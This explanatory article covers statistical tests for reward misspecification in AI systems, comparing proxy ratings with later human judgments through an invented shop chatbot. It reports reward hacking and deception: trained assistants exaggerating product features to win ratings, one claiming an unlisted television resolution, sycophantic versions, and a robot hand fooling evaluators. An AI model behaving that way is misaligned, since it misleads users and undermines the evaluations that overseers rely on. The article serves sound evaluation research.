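# Testing a proxy reward against later human judgment to detect misspecification

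## What the test compares and what it is meant to show

Developers of AI systems can rarely train on the outcome they want, so they train on a proxy score, such as a user's rating at the end of a chat or the share of automated tests that generated code passes. If the proxy is poor, training can raise the score while the outcome stays the same or gets worse. Developers can check for this by having people judge the same outputs later, separately from training, and testing whether the two sets of numbers differ by more than chance would produce. Econometricians call this kind of check a specification test. They compare quantities that should agree if a model's assumptions hold, and treat a large disagreement as evidence that some assumption has failed.

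The problem is most familiar from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers collect people's evaluations of a system's outputs, train a second model, called the reward model, to imitate those evaluations, and then adjust the system so that its outputs score well with the reward model.

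### An invented shopping assistant

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a chat assistant that helps customers choose products. At the end of each chat, the customer gives the assistant one to five stars, and the shop trains the assistant to earn more stars. Thirty days after delivery, the shop asks some of these customers to rate the advice again, now that they have used what they bought. The shop does not use these second ratings in training.

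The end-of-chat rating is the *proxy reward*, the measurable score on which the shop trains the system. The *target* is what the shop cares about, how well the advice served the customer, which nobody observes directly. The after-use rating is a *held-out judgment*, a human assessment of the same outputs that is separate from the proxy and plays no part in training or selection. The *policy* is the particular version of the system whose outputs receive the scores. If the shop retrains its assistant, it has a new policy, and earlier results may not apply.

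A customer might give a chat a high star rating after a friendly, confident recommendation, then find that the blender doesn't crush ice. Casper and colleagues make the general point that reward models learn what people approve of, which can differ from what is good for them. They also describe a robotic hand trained to grasp an object using feedback from people who watched flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the evaluators could not tell from the images that it had grasped nothing.

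A second round of end-of-chat ratings would not help much in the blender case. Casper and colleagues note that developers usually evaluate a reward model with the same signal they trained it on, human approval, so training and evaluation tend to fail together. Waiting thirty days matters because the customer learns something in that time.

### Two ways for a reward to be misspecified

*Misspecification* is a systematic difference between the proxy reward and the target, unlike random error, which averages out. A customer who accidentally taps four stars instead of five adds random error. If customers tend to give an extra star to advice that sounds confident, the error is systematic, and collecting more ratings will not remove it.

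One is *omission*: the reward leaves out something people want, or pays for something they do not. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a reward of this kind as a mixture,

r(x, z) = α·q(x, z) + (1 − α)·s(x, z),

where x is the prompt, z the response, q the response's true acceptability and s a spurious component. RLHF then multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), where a smaller λ means harder optimisation. Suppose that α is 0.8, and that two recommendations would serve the customer equally well but one sounds more confident, so that its s is higher by 1. Its reward is higher by 0.2. With λ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the confident answer over the other by e², about 7. With λ at 0.05 the factor is e⁴, about 55. The reward is the same in both cases. How far the stars drift from the target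 therefore depends on the policy as well as on the reward, and a test result belongs to the version of the assistant that produced the outputs.

Omissions do not always do damage. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) plots proxy reward against true reward for models of different sizes, and not all of the faulty rewards there led to misaligned behaviour. Reward hacking, in which a system raises its score at the expense of the real goal, occurred even where proxy and true reward were positively correlated, though not where the correlation was high. So the shop cannot rule out reward hacking just because customers who liked the chat also tend to like the product.

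The other origin is *feedback-model error*. Here the judgments may contain everything the developers need, but the statistical model that turns them into a reward rests on a false assumption about how people produce them. Many reward models learn from comparisons between two responses through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(person prefers response 1 to response 0) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₀))).

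Under this formula, a 60–40 split in favour of one response means its reward is higher by ln(1.5), about 0.41. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always value actions of type A at 1. They value actions of type B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, where they overlook the actions' value. The average for B is 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward ranks A above B.

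Limited attention can also distort the learned reward. A person may choose each of two answers about equally often because the answers are about equally good, or because telling them apart takes more attention than the person can spare. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the fitted model can reverse the order of two items even when every pairwise majority agrees with the true ranking. The fitted ranking depends partly on which comparisons the developers asked for.

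Disagreement between people adds to this problem. Casper and colleagues call the standard approach "doubly-misspecified" because one person's values are hard to capture in a reward function and a single function cannot represent a diverse society. The studies they cite report agreement rates of 63% to 77%, both among annotators and between annotators and researchers, and current methods mostly treat the disagreement as noise. The harm from a wrong feedback model varies widely, though. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work in which wrong assumptions about the options a person was choosing among sometimes changed performance drastically and in some specific cases did not reduce it at all.

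Comparing a proxy reward with later judgments works better for detecting omissions from the reward than for detecting errors that also affect the later judgments. For example, if laptop buyers give fewer stars than equally satisfied candle buyers, but the shop's reward model assumes everyone uses stars alike, the reward for good laptop advice will be too low. The after-use ratings come from the same laptop buyers, so the two ratings will agree and the test won't detect the error.

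### Hypothesis testing with the shop's numbers

Customers may use stars differently in the two surveys, so the shop first needs a *calibration function*, a fitted rule that predicts the expected held-out judgment from a proxy score. Suppose the shop already has one from earlier data and draws 400 purchases at random from chats with the current assistant. From the chat ratings, the rule predicts an average after-use rating of 4.10, but the customers' actual average is 3.95. The shop then tests whether the shortfall of 0.15 stars could be due to chance.

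The *null hypothesis* is the claim the test is designed to refute, here that the true average shortfall for this policy is zero. The *standard error* measures how much the observed average would typically vary from one random sample to another. If the differences between actual and predicted ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, the standard error is 1.2/√400, or 0.06, and the shortfall is 2.5 standard errors. The *p-value*, here about 0.012, is the probability of an average difference at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. It is often misread as the probability that the reward is sound.

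The *false-alarm rate*, which statisticians call the size of the test, is the probability of rejecting a sound reward. The shop chooses it before looking at the data. At the conventional 5%, the shop rejects the reward if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.12 stars, as it does here. The null hypothesis can also cover a range of values. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which concerns evaluations that rely on an imperfect AI judge, uses a null that covers every value at or above a threshold. The false-alarm rate is highest at the threshold, so a bound that holds there holds for the whole range. A shop that would accept a shortfall of 0.05 stars might similarly use a null that covers every shortfall up to that size.

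*Power* is the probability that the test rejects when the reward is misspecified by a stated amount. If the true shortfall is 0.15 stars, 400 purchases give a power of about 70%. With 100 purchases, the standard error doubles and the power falls to about 24%, so the shop would miss the problem about three times in four. Tests used in practice can also have low power. *Increasing the Power of Specification Tests* (Woutersen and Hausman, 2018) reports simulations of a widely used econometric test at a 5% false-alarm rate. In one set-up, the test detected a violation in 13% of runs with 200 observations and in 32% with 800.

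The shop's standard error is a little too small because the shop treated its prediction of 4.10 as exact, even though it estimated that number from data.

### Why a rejection concerns both ratings

*Specification Tests in Econometrics* (Hausman, 1976) sets out the general logic for regression models. The analyst needs two estimates of the same quantity. One is as precise as possible if the model is right, but biased if the model is wrong. The other is less precise, but misspecification does not affect it. If the model is right, the expected difference between the estimates is zero, while misspecification makes them diverge. In the shop, the chat ratings are plentiful but may be flawed. The after-use ratings are few and slow to arrive, but the shop hopes they lack the flaw it is looking for.

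The test depends on the after-use rating tracking how well the advice served the customer. Hausman's second estimate is trustworthy by construction, given assumptions that the analyst can write down, but no theorem gives the same guarantee for an after-use rating. People may mark the assistant down because the courier was late or because the product went on sale a week after they bought it, or the survey may have drawn mostly annoyed customers. Any of these could produce a shortfall of 0.15 stars even if the chat ratings were a good proxy.

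A rejection shows only that the proxy, the held-out judgment and the rule linking them cannot all be right. To blame the proxy, the shop needs *identifying assumptions*, which are conditions that the data at hand do not prove. Three Spotify researchers, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), attach such a condition to their own test in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*. They ask whether responses simulated by a language model can replace human participants in product experiments, and they compare human outcomes with the outcomes that a calibration function predicts from the simulated ones. A rejection refutes their main assumption if the calibration function is correct.

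### What the test adds to two diverging curves

Researchers often look for misspecification by eye. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) plots the normalised reward that each reward model predicts and the share of final answers that are correct during training on mathematics problems. It describes a widening gap between the two lines as a typical sign of reward hacking. This method works well when the gap is large and a computer can check the answers, but the shop has a modest gap and a few hundred opinions. An analyst could also make the lines on the shop's chart meet or separate by rescaling either one.

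With a formal test, the shop must say in advance what would count as agreement and how much disagreement it will attribute to chance. The test also helps the shop interpret a failure to reject. Hausman distinguishes a small estimated departure with a small standard error, which is little evidence against the model, from an estimate with a large standard error, which indicates that the test lacked power. If the shop had sampled 100 purchases and found a shortfall of 0.05 stars with a standard error of 0.12, the test would have lacked power, because at the 5% level it could rule out neither a true shortfall of zero nor one of 0.25 stars.

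Even when the test is precise and does not reject the reward, the reward may still be misspecified. Persson and colleagues point out that their condition can hold for past experiments and fail for new ones, and the shop faces the same risk each time it retrains. Errors can also cancel in an average, for example if the chat ratings are too high for blenders and too low for kettles.

A rejection may not matter much. With 40,000 purchases, the standard error would be 0.006, and the shop would reject over a shortfall of 0.015 stars, which no customer would notice. Woutersen and Hausman say that tests based on a difference between two estimates are popular partly because the analyst can judge whether the difference is large enough to matter as well as whether it is statistically significant. The shop should therefore report the 0.15-star difference next to the p-value. Neither number shows whether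 the cause is an omission or a feedback-model error.

### Published tests of reward models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a Hausman-type test of a reward model. Searches of the preprint literature under the test's usual names found none, though the idea may exist under another name, for instance in work on inferring rewards from behaviour. Other published formal tests on rewards include two from 2025, neither of which compares the reward with a later human judgment. *Reward Auditor* tests whether a reward model behaves differently on original and perturbed inputs, shuffling the "original" and "perturbed" labels many times to learn how large a difference chance alone produces. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* tests whether one answer's reward is higher than another's, given the uncertainty in the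 fitted model.

The closest procedure is the mean residual test in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025). It takes a small sample from each new policy and checks whether the average trusted label matches the average predicted by the calibrated cheap scores. The shop needs a test of this form, although the trusted labels in the paper's experiments came from GPT-5, not from people.

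## Choosing the later judgment: who judges, when and with what knowledge

The shop asks its customers to rate the advice again thirty days after delivery. It could instead ask them after a day, pay experts to read the chats, or have someone judge the advice without knowing how the purchase turned out. Each of these would count as a held-out judgment, but they could easily produce different gaps. The shop wants a judgment that does not share the proxy's likely flaws.

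### Why an early rating is partly a forecast

When a customer gives the chat its stars, she has not used the product yet. Her rating depends on how well she expects the purchase to turn out, and much of what she expects comes from the assistant. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, formalise this idea. (RLHS stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, the training method they propose.) They define a person's utility as the sum of rewards over the N steps after the chat ends at time k:

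U = Σ γᵗ·r(sₜ, aₜ), for t from k to k + N,

where sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is the person's action and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Let EU(s, z) be the expected utility if the chat leaves the world in state s and the person in state of mind z. Then:

- The *foresight value* is the average of EU(s, z) over the states that the person believes are possible, weighted by how likely they seem to that person.
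- The *hindsight value* is the average of EU(s, z) over the states that are likely according to a model of the world, which developers can keep separate from the assistant's output.

The state of mind z appears in both values, because advice changes what people buy. In the foresight value only, z also changes the estimate of what the product is like, and the assistant can raise that estimate by exaggerating.

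Suppose a blender has a 30% chance of crushing ice. The customer values a blender that crushes ice at 1, one that doesn't at −1, and buying nothing at 0. If the assistant tells her the true odds, she expects −0.4 from buying and doesn't buy, so her foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the assistant convinces her that the chance is 90%, she buys. Her foresight value is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but her hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Training on end-of-chat ratings would favour the exaggeration. Asking her again an hour later wouldn't reveal the problem, because she would still believe the chance is 90%.

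How long the shop should wait depends on how much later rewards count. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees only the first N steps of the outcome, the rewards after that account for at most a fraction γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible difference in utility. With γ at 0.9 per day, this bound is 43% after a week and 4% after thirty days. For something the customer expects to use for years, γ might be closer to 0.99 per day, and the bound after thirty days would still be 73%. The proof also assumes that people weigh the outcomes they see without bias, which is doubtful.

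### Training on simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each scenario, the assistant gets a table of three options, each with a price and eight features. The user cannot see the features and has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution.

The ratings used for training came from Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, rather than from people. The model simulated a user who chose an option and then picked which of two assistants had given better service. In the hindsight condition, it also simulated what happened after the choice, and the simulated user learned this before giving feedback.

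Because the researchers built the scenarios, they could calculate the target exactly, which the shop can't do. True utility is 0 if the user buys nothing and −1 if the chosen option lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

When the researchers trained models on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell. For one small model, Llama-2-7B, trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, satisfaction ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and true utility at −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction ended at 0.41 and true utility at 0.18. The restaurant and course settings showed the same divergence under immediate feedback. It also appeared with a training method that uses no separate reward model,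 where satisfaction ended at 0.95 and true utility at −0.51.

In one transcript, a simulated customer needed 8K resolution. The trained assistant recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest that had it, though the product data did not specify that television's resolution. The customer bought the television.

Liang and colleagues also subtract utility from satisfaction and call the difference a misalignment gap. The sign of this gap shows the direction of the problem well enough, but its size means little without a calibration function.

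To test a language model as a simulated customer, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model's preferred store matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 74%, and a majority vote hides how much individuals differ.

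### The human study

In a separate study, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 real participants online. Half used a model trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with simulated hindsight. Each participant received a product requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose to keep or return the item. The researchers used the returns to measure regret.

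| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer with only the immediate ratings would have called the two models equal, or slightly preferred the worse one. The models' second ratings differ by more than a point. For the model trained on immediate feedback, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility (p = 0.47).

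The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 happened because buyers learned a fact. Time passing had little to do with it, since the median participant finished in under five minutes.

The drop would probably be smaller in a real shop. The researchers told participants exactly what they needed and whether they had got it. Real customers have vaguer needs, and some will never test the feature the assistant was wrong about.

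### Delayed ratings in everyday use

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected delayed ratings from people using chatbots in daily life. Their browser extension, BITE, requested a rating when a conversation concerned one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel or homework. It requested a second rating when the user opened an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation. The second request included the original prompt and response. This is worth copying because participants found it hard to reassess advice they could not reconstruct.

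Eight people used BITE for two weeks. The researchers captured 182 conversations, and 71 of these received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Users lowered their trust in the response 32 times and raised it 8 times (p = 0.045). Accuracy ratings went down 20 times and up 3 times, and relevance ratings went down 36 times and up 18 times, but neither change was statistically significant.

The interviews make a drop in later ratings plausible. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and a colleague replied that the policy had been repealed. Ratings could also rise. A participant who read several papers after discussing a school project rated the answer more accurate than before.

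The p-value for trust is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questionnaire had six items: helpfulness, accuracy, relevance, trust, clarity and harm. If nothing had changed on any of them and the items were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The Bonferroni correction divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05/6 = 0.0083. The result for trust misses this threshold, and would also miss the threshold of 0.01 obtained by counting only the five items with reported results.

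Ratings also cluster by person. Eight people supplied the 71 pairs, about nine each, and someone who grows suspicious of chatbots may mark down all nine. If the 40 trust revisions were independent, a simple test on the 32–8 split would give a p-value of about 0.0002. The published value is 0.045, so the researchers presumably compared one summary per person. The clarity ratings also suggest this, because all 29 revisions were downward, yet the p-value was 0.068. The usual approximation to their test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, gives that value for just four numbers that all fall on the same side of zero. The shop should likewise treat each customer, rather than each chat, as one observation and name one main question in advance.

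Gebreegziabher and colleagues call their findings exploratory. About 69% of the interactions concerned homework, and an email on the same topic does not prove that the user acted on the advice. The researchers also cannot separate better judgment from hindsight bias, people's tendency to believe afterwards that they knew all along. The study mainly shows that such data can be collected, and it gives only tentative evidence that trust tends to fall.

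### Asking the user or an outsider

Asking the same user has an obvious advantage, because users know what they wanted. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), an AI agent plays a user with a particular need while another agent carries out tasks for it. Two outside human annotators also rated the results. Their ratings were within one point of the simulated user's on 78% and 80% of outputs at delivery, but on only 65% after the simulated user had checked the result. The simulated user's ratings also separated successful from failed outputs better than outside ratings did.

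People have trouble guessing how others feel. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators read two dialogues and chose which system the user would find more satisfying, or "about the same". They agreed 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.189 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), readers labelled the emotions in other people's posts, and their kappa with the writers' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45.

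Outsiders judge the practical qualities of a chat more reliably than the social ones. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had people judge transcripts of chats much like the shop's. Ratings of accuracy, usefulness and satisfaction were moderately reliable when pooled across several raters, while ratings of rapport and humanness were much less so. Many of the scales also reflected a single general impression of quality, so a shop that asked outsiders for six scores per chat might get closer to one score's worth of information.

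The case for outsiders is that users may never find out that the advice was wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines more than 500,000 conversations that users of the Claude assistant had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. An AI classifier looked for signs that the assistant had distorted a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values, often with expressions of regret, got fewer thumbs up than average, while those with signs that users had adopted false beliefs got more. Someone who still believes a false claim after thirty days will probably rate the advice highly again, but an outsider with access to the facts could catch the error.

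### The accuracy–approval gap

What the later judge has to rate also matters. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The baseline had no special instructions. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, the "soft-sycophantic" version to affirm the user before raising any concern, and the "hard-sycophantic" version to agree even against its own knowledge.

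Naveed and Fain randomly assigned each of 200 people to one of the four versions to discuss three policy topics, such as a four-day working week. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 0.64 and 0.52 points, both significant. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the baseline, which already agreed with users' stated views much of the time.

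The accuracy ranking was quite different. The researchers asked each version factual questions and then repeatedly challenged its answers. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the soft-sycophantic version 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic version 8.7%. On a general knowledge test without challenges, all four scored between 53% and 54%, so the gaps came from how often each version kept its correct answers when challenged, rather than from differences in knowledge.

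In a second study, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on two emails. The final drafts, graded by an AI, did not differ significantly in quality. The objective version's firmness didn't measurably help, though the emails may have been too easy to show a difference.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in conversations about policy, where there is often no correct answer, so their results are not direct evidence that people prefer wrong answers. People may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement with them. All the ratings were immediate, so we don't know whether the gap would have closed after a month.

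Even so, the shop should not use "How satisfied are you with the assistant?" as its later question. If customers like agreement, they could rate an agreeable assistant highly both times, and the test would detect little misspecification. The answer to "Does the product do what you told the assistant you needed?" depends less on how pleasant the chat was. The shop would also have to decide whether a respectful manner is part of good advice. If it is, some of the objective version's lower ratings reflect a real shortcoming.

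### Whether the judge should know the outcome

The experiments on hindsight make a strong case for telling judges what happened, but the main argument against it is outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision higher when it turns out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated a classic experiment with 692 people. Participants read about a physician or patient who chose a heart operation that would relieve pain and add about five years of life expectancy, but that killed 8% of the people who had it. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the physician's decision at 1.81 if the operation succeeded and at 0.45 if it failed. Even people who said that outcomes should not count showed the bias.

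Averaging over many customers does not fully remove the bias. If 8% of such operations fail, the average rating is 1.70. If the failure rate rises to 20% for reasons the physician could not have known, the average falls to 1.54, although the decisions are no worse. A faulty batch of blenders could lower the shop's after-use ratings in the same way.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if we consider what the adviser could have known. In the shopping experiments, the chatbot had the product table, so claiming a feature that the table did not list was bad advice regardless of what the customer later thought of the television. In the medical example, the physician knew only the odds. Ideally, the later judge should know every fact available when the advice was given, but not how chance events turned out.

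Experts can judge without knowing how the purchase turned out if the shop gives them the chat and the product data but no record of returns or complaints. Customers can't, because they own the blender, but the shop can at least ask them separately whether the assistant described the product correctly and whether they are happy with it. A low score on only the second question would suggest bad luck or a need the customer never mentioned.

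### Hiding the source

Judges may also react to who they think wrote the advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as more reliable and more empathic when its label named a human author rather than an AI, by 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations. If a label affected the shop's after-use ratings as strongly, it would shift them by about 0.34 stars, given their standard deviation of 1.2 stars. That is more than twice the shortfall that the shop is worried about. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* reports a similar finding by Rubin and colleagues. In nine studies with 6,282 people, participants found the same AI-written replies more supportive when they thought a human had written them.

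Outside experts can judge blind. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing which came from a human and which from a model. Software maintainers who review AI-written code can also judge blind if someone removes the signs of its origin. Customers know they talked to an AI, but the shop doesn't have to tell them which version. A general dislike of AI then affects judgments of old and new versions alike, and the calibration function corrects for it as long as it stays constant. Experts should not see the star rating either, since it could bias their judgment towards it.

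### What each choice costs

Many people don't respond after a long delay. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later. Only 439 (37.1%) completed the second survey. At that rate the shop would have to ask 1,078 customers to get its 400 ratings, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. More people should respond after thirty days than after a year, but in the BITE study only 39% of conversations received both ratings within two weeks, in part because the second request depended on a matching email.

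Experts are slow and expensive. Each comparison in *GDPval* took over an hour on average, so 400 chats of similar difficulty would take more than 400 hours with one expert per chat. Those experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, which is a reason to pay at least two per chat. The 200 shoppers in the hindsight experiment earned $1.10 each, and 400 ratings at that price would cost $440 before fees, but those shoppers were judging products they did not own.

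Simulated hindsight is even cheaper, and it worked well for training. True utility ended at 0.18 when the large model predicted the outcomes, and at 0.12 even when the small assistant's own model did. A shop that trains on simulated hindsight has a better proxy, but it still has to test that proxy against held-out, after-use ratings from people who know the real outcome.

Circumstances also change while the shop waits. A customer may have moved house, found the same blender for less or read a bad review. In the companionship survey, 108 of the 439 people who returned no longer used chatbots. Feelings can also fade on their own. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which an AI that sought a relationship with its users lifted their mood more than one that avoided it. This effect shrank with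 each session, and the users' psychosocial health did not improve. A late rating of such an assistant could fall because the advice was poor or because the novelty had worn off.

Asking for a rating can affect the answer. One BITE participant said the repeated surveys had made the chatbot's flattery more noticeable. The shop may also have retrained its assistant by the time the thirty-day ratings are in, so the ratings would apply to a version nobody uses any more.

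The shop could test how long it needs to wait by asking some customers, chosen at random, after a week and the rest after thirty days. If the two groups give the same average rating, the shorter wait is enough. If the later ratings are lower, the shop should ask those customers what they found out in the meantime.

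## What should agree if the reward is sound

Once the after-use ratings arrive, the shop has two numbers for each purchase, the proxy reward and the rating. For most proxy rewards, the difference between them would mean little, so the shop first has to decide which quantities should be equal if the reward is sound. There are at least four reasonable answers.

### Why raw scores cannot be subtracted

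Training uses a reward to compare outputs, and the reward has no natural zero or unit. In the formula for RLHF given earlier, the odds of one answer over another change by a factor of exp((r₁ − r₀)/λ). If the shop adds 10 to every score, the 10 cancels. If it doubles every score, the effect is the same as halving λ, so training pushes harder towards the same answers.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the score of answer a to prompt x into three parts:

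r(x, a) = q(x, a) + b(x) + e(x, a).

Here q is the answer's quality, b is an offset shared by all answers to that prompt, and e is an error that varies from answer to answer. A large b makes the average score much too high, but only e can change which answer wins. The difference between the average score and the average human rating combines b and e.

For tasks with many steps, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. The rewards may differ only by a combination of these changes:

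- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each move from state s to state s′, for some function Φ (these additions cancel along the way, so they favour no policy)
- moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

Ordinary distance is a poor measure of whether two rewards rank policies the same way. R and 1,000·R are far apart but rank policies identically, while 0.001·R and −0.001·R are almost equal but rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate address this by standardising both rewards before measuring the distance. Their method requires both reward functions in full, but the shop has only a sample of after-use ratings.

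A raw difference between the reward and human ratings is hard to interpret. For example, *CogEvol* (2026) describes a family of models that generate slides and interactive teaching pages, and compares their automated reward with independent human ratings of 128 pages. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings averaged 0.25.

The developers attribute the difference of 0.29 to the rater's greater use of the low end of the scale. That is plausible, because the two sets of scores ranked the pages similarly (a rank correlation of 0.749). A constant excess in the reward would not have affected training, because their method compares each page only with others made from the same prompt. But a reward that scored attractive pages with broken controls too highly could also average 0.54.

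### Four null hypotheses

Write R for the proxy reward, Y for the held-out judgment and E_π for the average over outputs of policy π.

**Equal means.** The simplest null hypothesis is

E_π[Y] = E_π[R].

Testing whether the two averages are equal makes sense only if they share a scale. Some do. If an AI judge estimates the probability that a person will prefer the first of two answers, and its estimates average 70% over many pairs, people should prefer the first answer about 70% of the time. The shop's two ratings both run from one to five stars, but customers may be stricter in an email survey than at the end of a friendly chat. If a sound assistant averages 4.3 stars at the end of the chat and 4.0 after use, then with enough data the shop would conclude that the averages differ, even though nothing was wrong.

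**Zero mean residual.** The calibration function deals with the difference in scale. For a given star rating r, it is the average after-use rating among customers of an earlier assistant π₀ who gave that many stars:

f(r) = E_π₀[Y | R = r].

If customers who gave the earlier assistant five stars averaged 4.3 after use, then f(5) = 4.3. (A later section covers how to fit f.) The *residual* of a purchase is Y − f(R), and the null hypothesis for the new assistant is

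E_π[Y − f(R)] = 0.

This is the test from the first section, where the mean residual was −0.15. Landesberg and Narayan point out that this condition is exactly what the shop needs to predict the new assistant's average after-use rating correctly from its stars. The prediction can still be wrong for particular kinds of purchase.

Calibration hides any flaws the stars already had under the earlier assistant, though. If that assistant flattered its customers, f already discounts the stars they gave, and a new assistant that flatters them in the same way will show no residual. The null hypothesis is therefore only that the stars have not become a worse guide since calibration, and they may have been a poor one all along. The shop should also look at the shape of f. If f(5) were lower than f(4), customers who gave five stars would be less satisfied later than those who gave four, and training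 for five stars would be a bad idea whatever the residuals were.

The same problem arises when f has other inputs. Landesberg and Narayan include response length, because AI judges often favour long responses regardless of quality. This improves their predictions, but it also removes the length bias from the residuals. To test whether a reward gives too much credit for length, an evaluator should leave length out of f and check the residuals of long and short responses separately.

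**Zero residual in every group.** A stricter null hypothesis requires

E_π[Y − f(R) | g, I] = 0

for every group g on a list, such as blender purchases, and every band I of predicted ratings, such as 4.0 to 4.5. Computer scientists call the approximate version of this condition *multicalibration*. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts whether an answer contains made-up facts. If medicine is one of the groups, its predictions must be right on average for medical questions too.

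This condition catches errors that cancel in the overall average, as in the earlier example of blenders and kettles. A theorem in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) shows how large these errors can be. For example, a judge might always assign a 50% chance that people will prefer the first answer. Suppose people always prefer it in one group that makes up 20% of cases, and prefer it 37.5% of the time elsewhere. The overall rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 50%, so the judge is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 50 percentage points in that group.

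An early version of the CogEvol reward judged interactive pages from screenshots, which cannot show whether a game works. The developers later added a program that operates the controls, and used the new reward to score two models, one trained with each version. Over 500 pages, the model trained with the screenshot reward averaged 59.6 out of 100 and the other averaged 63.7. On the 60 pages that were games, they averaged 18.8 and 57.6.

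*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines an algorithm that helped select patients for extra care in the American health system. The algorithm predicted how much patients would cost, as a proxy for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They found the problem by comparing the scores with measures of health. Checking the scores against later costs would not have revealed it, because the scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

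The test covers only the groups on the list. The shop could add groups for product types, first-time customers and long chats, but each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm, and small groups have few ratings.

**Same ordering of policies.** The last null hypothesis ignores levels and requires that, for every pair of policies under consideration,

E_π₁[R] > E_π₂[R] exactly when E_π₁[Y] > E_π₂[Y].

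Suppose three versions of the assistant average 4.2, 4.4 and 4.5 stars, and their after-use averages are 3.7, 3.9 and 3.8. Ranking them by stars correctly places the first version last but reverses the other two. If the after-use averages were 2.7, 2.9 and 3.0, the ranking would be right even though each star average was 1.5 too high.

### Which null hypothesis to test

The right choice depends on how the shop will use the scores. The table assumes that each null hypothesis holds for every version of the assistant being compared.

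| Null hypothesis | What follows from it | Decision it serves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal means | Average raw scores rank the versions correctly | Quoting the raw score as the outcome |
| Zero mean residual | Average calibrated scores rank the versions correctly | Predicting a version's after-use rating, for example to see if it meets a launch standard |
| Zero residual in every group | Zero mean residual, overall and in each listed group | Using scores to decide which chats or customers need attention |
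| Same ordering of policies | None of the others | Choosing which version to release |

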